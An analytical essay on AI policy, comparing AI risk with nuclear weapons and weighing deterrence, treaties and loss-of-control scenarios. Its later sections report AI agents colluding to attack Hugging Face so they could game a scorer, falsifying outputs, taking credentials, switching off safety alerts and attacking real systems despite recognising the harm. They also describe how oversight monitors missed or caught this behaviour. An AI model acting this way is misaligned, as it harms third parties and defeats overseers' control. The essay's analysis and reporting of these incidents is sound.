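Complying with fifty state laws could be expensive even if each is cheap to follow. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China" through a patchwork of state laws. Her worry is reasonable, but so far only California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws, and a company can reuse much of the safety plan it writes for one state in another.

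The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought this provision made it do more harm than good. The three bills now before Congress would add federal rules while leaving stronger state laws in place.

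### A voluntary review that stopped being voluntary

Opponents of licensing often say that a light approval process will become stricter, and the events of June 2026 support them. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their best models for up to 30 days before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the order that took Anthropic's models offline.

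*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that by 26 June only customers approved by the administration could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers" (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July a White House official denied that the government approves releases. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

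However, this approval system grew without any AI safety law. Refusing to pass one therefore doesn't keep the government out, and it leaves companies with no deadline or clear standard to meet. A statute could set both, and could require a judge's consent, as Anthropic's draft does. The law might still expand later, but Congress would have to vote for the change or an agency would have to defend it in court.

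### Where a rule could change who leads

The race argument is very weak against requiring safety plans, incident reports and audits of large developers, which use up days of a lead of months. It is somewhat stronger against requiring approval before release, though a firm deadline of 30 days or less would address most of that objection. It is strongest against rules that stop American companies from using their newest models to build the next ones while Chinese companies continue to do so. Whether such a rule is still worthwhile depends on how much danger it prevents.

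Some safety rules could lengthen America's lead over China. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. He thinks the race argument applies better to laws about using AI, such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act. As he describes it, any school, hospital or business that used AI to make decisions about people would have to assess it for discrimination every year. That burden would fall on thousands of organisations with no AI specialists, and he expects China to compete hardest in putting AI to use.

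Chip policy affects the American lead far more than any of these safety rules. Alexander cites a forecast that freely selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. By his conversion, that would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months, compared with three to six days for the safety rules.

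## How AI compares with nuclear weapons

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only about its priority. Someone could have signed while thinking that extinction from AI is much less likely than nuclear war, or that AI works nothing like a bomb.

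People may compare AI with nuclear weapons on scale (how many people could die), strategy (whether states will race, deter each other or strike first) or governance (whether licences, inspections and treaties would work again), and the comparison can hold for one of these but fail for another.

### What "nuclear-scale" means in deaths

In a widely cited 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled how soot from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight, how far harvests and fish catches would fall, and how many people would have no food two years later if international trade stopped. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs about the size of Hiroshima's would kill 27 million people directly and leave 255 million without food. A war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 larger weapons would kill 360 million directly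 and leave more than 5 billion without food.

The famine figures depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would send up far less. Even without famine, a large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions. The World Health Organization linked almost 15 million deaths to Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, so a pandemic started with AI's help would have to be far worse than Covid to count as nuclear-scale. Human extinction would be worse than any war in the study, since even the largest leaves more than a billion survivors.

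### The technologies side by side

A nuclear weapon kills by blast, heat and radiation. An AI model has to act through something else, such as a pathogen someone makes with its advice or a power grid it breaks into. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects to the phrase "AI arms race" partly because AI is software and "not easily made lethal". The extra steps give defenders chances to intervene, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also make the danger harder to predict, because nobody can list in advance every way they could lead to harm.

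The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. No AI system has caused harm on that scale, which weakens the comparison. The bomb was also once only a prediction, but physicists could support it with calculations. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Their figure was much too low, but their reasoning was sound. AI researchers have no equation for how capable a model must be to become dangerous.

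A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for AI because few factories can make them. But physics sets the minimum for a bomb, while AI developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, as Moonshot did when it came close to GPT-5. A fixed limit on chips would therefore restrain developers a little less each year.

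An AI model is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Soviet spies stole detailed bomb designs from Los Alamos in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years and a vast industrial effort to build a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, and Moonshot gave away the weights of its Kimi K3 model. A government can lock up a warhead at any time, but controls on a model have to work before its release.

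**Civilian use.** Power stations can run on uranium that is useless for a bomb, so a ban on making more weapons-grade material would do very little harm to the world economy. AI has no similar line between civilian and military use. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's software also finds them in a hospital's, and limiting the best models would delay their benefits as well as their dangers.

Governments have owned every nuclear weapon ever built, while private companies own most frontier models. A US president can order the air force to close a missile silo, but would need legal power to check on American AI companies and stop them in order to promise China that they will limit their training runs. Any international agreement of this kind would therefore require domestic safety rules.

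AI is harder than nuclear weapons to count from satellite photographs. Satellites can photograph data centres as well as missile silos and bombers, but two data centres with the same number of chips may contain models of very different ability, and a data centre that serves chatbots looks much like one used to design weapons.

**Accidents.** Nuclear weapons do nothing until someone launches them, and the worst near-disasters have been false alarms. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a malfunction. AI could cause a disaster that nobody chose, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests. Deterrence works by frightening the people who make decisions, so it offers no protection against an AI that acts without them.

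### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies nuclear strategy to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI. They expect that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it. Because each side could do this to the other, neither would dare to build one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

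A state would carry out its threats in stages, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The rival would have a chance to back down at each stage. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger should be thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement, an extreme form of recursive self-improvement.

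Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find most of them missing or doubtful here:

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch | Progress is gradual |
| Visible threat | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Projects may be hidden, and their abilities are hard to judge |
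| Known culprit | The launch site gives it away | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Ability to respond survives an attack | Very likely | Unknown |
| Response succeeds | Missiles are very hard to stop | Data centres can be rebuilt and training moved |
| Owner keeps control | Weapons are inert | Advanced AI might escape |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have adopted the idea |

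Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who did it, and it doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike. This is a good answer to the rows about culprits and survival, but it leaves open whether a state could see the danger in time and whether sabotage would work.

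David Abecassis doubts both in *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence. AI takes over research bit by bit, so a developer can approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack. A foreign government would also have to judge abilities that the developers can't predict. Hendrycks and his co-authors say threats could force a rival to accept inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection.

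Sabotage may also only delay a rival's progress. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other and both kept advancing. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is an easier target, since the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and most companies' security is lax.

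Hendrycks and Khoja quote a more basic objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. A country loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or suffers the sabotage, so it may as well try. If winning is worth V, losing the programme is worth zero, and sabotage works 80% of the time, then racing is worth 0.2V, which beats stopping. If the saboteur adds a punishment P, racing is worth 0.2V − 0.8P, so P must be at least a quarter of V to deter it. When the prize is world domination, that is an enormous punishment, and threatening it brings back the danger of a major war.

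The calculation leaves out the money wasted on a failed project, and that loss strengthens deterrence somewhat. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat is useful even against a country that races anyway, because protecting its data centres would use up resources and slow it down. But protection is also dangerous because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if projects became immune to hackers and covert agents, rivals could attack them only with missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1972 by agreeing to limit their missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable. In his chapter for Perry World House, Mueller notes that it would be hard to keep American AI vulnerable on purpose, since several private companies own it and much of it is duplicated.

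RAND researchers have proposed less dangerous ways to use Cold War experience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI develops. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and reassurance.

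MAIM is more convincing as a warning that frightened states might attack each other than as a plan for keeping the peace. Amodei said in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was beginning, which is close to Hendrycks' red line. When Trump and Xi met later that month, their governments announced a channel for discussing accidents, but neither announced a red line.

### From the Baruch Plan to inspections

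In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the mines, and no country could veto punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up, and refused to give up its veto. Each government's preferred order would have left the other exposed. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three years later.

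Amodei's proposal partly shares this difficulty, because it asks China to accept limits while the United States keeps its lead. But Stalin was already building a bomb in 1946, so a fairer offer to him might also have failed.

The agreements that worked came later and required less. The IAEA opened in 1957. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and then banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their civilian plants. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, using satellites to check compliance, and in 1987 they agreed to let each other's inspectors watch the destruction of an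 entire class of missiles.

Nuclear arms control has had good but incomplete results. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000. But Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

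The 1972 agreement is a warning for AI treaties. Satellite images showed missile launchers but not how many warheads each missile carried, so the agreement limited launchers. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile. A treaty that limited chips would similarly encourage developers to get more capability from each chip. It might still be worth having, as the missile limits were, but governments would have to tighten it regularly.

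Nuclear arms control was also slow. The partial test ban came 17 years after Baruch's speech, and limits on missiles came 26 years after it. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long, so they would need to start with measures that are already possible.

### What inspectors would have to check

An AI treaty would require each side to know where the other's advanced chips are and what they are used for, without learning the other's secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote another chapter in the Perry World House collection, think the need to protect secrets puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Countries could accept IAEA inspectors because a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. A thorough inspection of an AI model might expose its algorithms, its training data and the weaknesses of every military system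 that uses it. They therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for general-purpose models.

Their objection is weaker for rules about large training runs than for rules about what a model can do. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Governments keep a register of advanced chips and their owners.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training.
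3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer supplies a training history that accounts for the records.
4. Inspectors repeat small parts of the training to see whether the history is true.

The method would miss chips that a country had kept off the register and improvements that take little compute. It would also do nothing about a finished model that someone has already downloaded. Hendrycks and Khoja describe work on chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres as early but promising. Abecassis, who rejects their deterrence plan, also wants to watch chip factories and large concentrations of compute, because these are visible much earlier than a dangerous model. Chips seem to be the best place to start, though counting them would give only a rough idea of what a country's AI could do.

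Vaynman and Volpe would regulate military uses instead. They want leading states and companies to form a "cartel" that keeps military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by requiring separate hardware or digital watermarks. They cite long-range missiles and space rockets as a precedent. The superpowers deployed both in much the same way in the early 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while space rockets still stood in the open, so outsiders could tell them apart. Such a cartel could make agreements on weapons easier to check, but it would do little about a civilian model that escaped its developer's control.

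### What Trump and Xi agreed

Just before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to begin a dialogue on AI like the one the United States and the Soviet Union had during the Cold War (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November, and to a channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry also announced the channel.

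Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Afterwards he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more, well above most estimates from tests. The 1963 hotline didn't limit any weapons either, but it gave Washington and Moscow a way to keep a misunderstanding from becoming a war. An incident channel could do the same if, for example, AI agents that had escaped from an American company attacked a Chinese network.

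The November agreement was broader and less firm. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him referring to "major" military operations, which would exclude smaller ones. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

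Biden and Xi made an earlier, narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement reported in the Slovak newspaper Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. The danger was real, because the Soviet Union had built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to order a nuclear counterattack if its leaders were killed.

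### A tightly regulated technology

Nuclear technology is a strange model for people who want no rules on AI. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) observes that when the Soviet Union got the bomb, the United States didn't publish its own bomb designs or invite companies to build weapons without regulation. Chris Hyams used to run the jobs website Indeed and sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules, but the history supports his point. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government control of fissile material and kept information about nuclear weapons secret. Congress allowed private reactors in 1954, but only under government licence.

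Opponents of AI rules can reply that states raced to build bombs anyway. The United States had about 300 in 1950 and more than 31,000 by 1967. Licensing power stations didn't slow this down, because the government's weapons programme didn't need those licences. In AI, companies are racing, so licensing would delay them directly. Nuclear history therefore can't show that strict licensing of frontier models would be harmless to the American lead. Many supporters of nuclear power also blame heavy regulation for making reactors slow and expensive to build.

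But the reply supports a secret government project more than it supports leaving private companies alone, and even the government's project shows the harm haste can do. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

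## Could AI end or disempower humanity?

No AI system has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon, so anyone who expects one to must explain how it would happen. Most explanations involve AI systems escaping their developers' control, someone using AI to make a deadly pathogen, or AI helping to start a nuclear war. Each would take several steps, and by December 2026 some of these steps had happened while others were still conjecture. Even if humanity survived, people might lose the power to decide their own future, which researchers call disempowerment.

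### Losing control, step by step

| Step towards loss of control | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI system pursues its task by means its developer did not intend | Observed many times |
| It breaks into other organisations' computers | Observed |
| Separate agents cooperate without permission | Observed |
| It hides its actions from people | Partly observed |
| It keeps running somewhere its developer can't find or stop it | Not observed |
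| It influences the training of stronger successors | Not observed |
| It gains enough power to overrule governments | Conjecture |

Most of the evidence for the early steps comes from hacking tests in which developers or testers had switched off the usual safeguards.

The largest case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which its models had never solved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack.

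The agents already had a way to produce the answers. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents took some private data and many of Hugging Face's passwords and keys. Amodei wrote that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, even though one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May.

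OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns of behaviour: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, then carried on after another agent posted a "GO" message. Other agents refused to take part. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified output, but all the examples the investigators saw were obvious tests of a method for fooling the scorer.

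Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. None of this looks like a plan to take over the world, but theorists of AI risk have long predicted such behavior, because extra access and resources help with almost any goal, even a trivial one.

### Did the models think it was a game?

Anthropic found four incidents of its own. A search of about 141,000 records of its models' work found three, and the fourth was in records the search had missed. A later search of 481 million records found no others as serious. In all four, the instructions described a hacking exercise in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the model online. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.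 Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records.

In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that their targets were simulated. It revised that view in September. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning that favoured whatever conclusion let the model continue. It found no cooperation between agents, no attempt at concealment, and no goal beyond the exercise.

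In July, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately left on. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 were affected, or about one in five.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It attributed the behaviour to the model's persistence, open internet access, and set-up errors that made some runs look impossible to solve legitimately. The errors can't fully explain the behaviour, because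 the model also acted this way in runs it could have solved as intended.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had been mistaken about its target. They simulated the moment before the attack and edited the model's progress notes, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

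Six of the seven models in that experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. In Anthropic's own replay, the models differed more. Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of runs and three other models in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Newer models' better results are encouraging, but Järviniemi and colleagues think some of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. The experiments also covered only hacking exercises, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, so they can't establish how models behave in other work.

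There is less evidence of AI hiding its actions from people. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts meant to flag misbehaviour, and said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). OpenAI has published six more cases of unexpected behaviour. In a warning quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, it said these cases don't show how often such behaviour happens.

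For incidents like these to lead to disempowerment, agents would have to stay hidden after their developer started looking for them, and then influence the next, stronger models. Meanwhile, companies and governments would have to hand over so much work to AI that they could no longer take it back. OpenAI's agents did none of this, and once the company understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and locked away the main model's weights.

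### Pathogens and nuclear launches

AI could help cause a pathogen disaster even while under human control. This would require someone who wants to kill on a huge scale, an AI model that supplies knowledge the person lacks, successful laboratory work, and a disease that spreads faster than governments can respond.

The motive has a precedent in the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but neither killed anyone. The sect turned to the nerve gas sarin and used it to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

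There is also evidence that models have the knowledge. In 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical problem-solving in virology. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. But a test like this doesn't show whether AI can help someone do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site studied this by giving 153 beginners a series of laboratory tasks related to virology. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. Both results are out of date, because today's models are far more capable than those tested.

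Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, with or without AI. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a nuclear-scale disaster. Extinction would be much harder to cause, because the disease would also have to reach people on remote islands and in isolated settlements.

The nuclear route starts with a government that relies on AI for warnings or advice in a crisis. The AI makes a mistake or an enemy manipulates it, and leaders with minutes to decide trust its output, or have already delegated the launch to a machine. The Soviet Union's partly automatic Dead Hand is a precedent for delegating a launch, and false alarms have happened without AI. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, but think automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground.

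In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models run imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases the models launched nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and no government is known to have put a language model in charge of a launch. Nobody disputes the scale of a nuclear war, but it is uncertain how much AI adds to a danger that has existed since the 1950s.

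### Slow adoption and human control

The best-known alternative to these fears comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI model's ability from the power people give it. Hospitals, banks and armies adopt new technology slowly because they have to redesign their work and satisfy regulators. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors. They expect a system that misreads its instructions to fail in small jobs long before anyone trusts it with large ones.

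This argument doesn't depend on AI progress being slow, so better models don't refute it. But the incidents do raise a difficulty for it, because slow adoption limits only the access that people grant to AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face took access without permission.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary controls, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, to keep people in charge. OpenAI's findings support this view. The company found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same exercises when given the instructions and tools used for ChatGPT. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

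Anthropic, however, found that one type of monitor, an AI that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that the target was simulated. Another monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. So the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on exist, but neither company was using enough of them. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view still has a reason to require such controls by law.

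Narayanan and Kapoor still call AI a normal technology after the summer's incidents, though they now use the phrase "loss of control" for what happened. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. After the incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offered a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and people who work on AI safety in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*.

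### LeCun, Thorstad and Trump

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence nonsense. One reason is his prediction that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because text teaches them too little about the physical world. In a January 2022 interview, he doubted that any model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots could explain this by 2023.

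The prediction looks less accurate now. In Anthropic's incidents, models worked towards a goal for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch, and OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws. LeCun may still be right that robots need a different kind of AI, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds it. But an AI can do a great deal of damage through computers without understanding how physical objects behave.

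His other reason, which doesn't depend on the speed of progress, is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can choose what an AI pursues. Humans want to dominate, he argues, because they evolved as social animals. None of the investigators found a model seeking power for its own sake, which is consistent with his first claim. The attack on Hugging Face casts doubt on the second, because OpenAI's engineers did not choose it.

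David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that self-improving AI would rapidly outpace everyone else. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, that physical resources run short, and that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in ability. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, say his article may be among the strongest for the opposing view.

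Simple arithmetic shows how much harder ideas would have to become. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research it can do in a month, and that each doubling needs k times as much research as the one before. The time needed for a doubling then changes by a factor of

k/2

so progress speeds up if k is below 2 and slows down if k is above 2. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is spread over about 21 doublings, so each needed roughly 15% more research than the last, and k was about 1.15. If the same were true of AI, each doubling would take a little over half as long as the previous one.

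Ideas getting harder to find would therefore not be enough to prevent runaway self-improvement. Thorstad's point about slow steps is stronger, because AI researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for the same chips to finish their experiments. The faster progress that Amodei attributes to self-improvement began only in the summer of 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it will last. Even if Thorstad is right, his argument rules out only the fastest version of the loss-of-control route and has little bearing on the risks from pathogens or nuclear launches.

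Trump questions the people giving the warnings. At the United Nations in September, Kovac reported, he described AI's critics as "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. But the 12-year figure comes from a 2018 report in which the UN's climate panel wrote that emissions had to fall by about 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. The panel did not predict that everyone would die, and the planet has kept warming about as fast as most climate models projected.

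People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, so a new prediction deserves suspicion. But that record would look the same whether the danger was tiny or moderate, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Trump has not changed his mind about regulation, though he said in the same speech that "we have to be careful" with AI.

### What experts and forecasters expect

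The largest survey on the subject dates from 2023, before most of the evidence in this section existed. Katja Grace and colleagues got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals, about 15% of those they contacted. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

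The outcome in the second question is only one of the ways the outcome in the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. The researchers were probably responding to the wording, which also affected the dates they forecast. The survey's median forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give it an even chance of being able to automate every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

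In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had run a longer exercise, in which 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts spent months making predictions and debating them. It is more useful for the nuclear comparison because the participants judged both dangers. These are the median probabilities they gave for events before 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
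|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons do the same | 4% | 8% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The groups disagreed about whether AI or nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe, but both thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Months of debate hardly narrowed their disagreement.

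These figures are weak evidence of whether the danger is high or low. Forecasters get better at ordinary questions by finding out how often they were wrong, and nobody can do that with extinction. AI researchers know how models work, but that doesn't make them experts on pandemics or governments. People who worry most about AI may also be more likely to enter the field or answer a survey, while people whose careers depend on AI have a reason to understate the danger.

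The participants in the 2022 exercise also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the participants' timelines, but it doesn't show that they misjudged the danger.

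AI researchers seem to have become more pessimistic since then. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an AI conference in Berkeley where a leader of one AI company said that the Hugging Face incident had substantially increased his fear of losing control. However, a few hundred people at an event partly about AI risk are not a representative sample.

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages assigned to it guesswork. That is fair, but a legislator who ignores the risk is also relying on a guess that it is close to zero.

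### Too unlikely, too far off or too small

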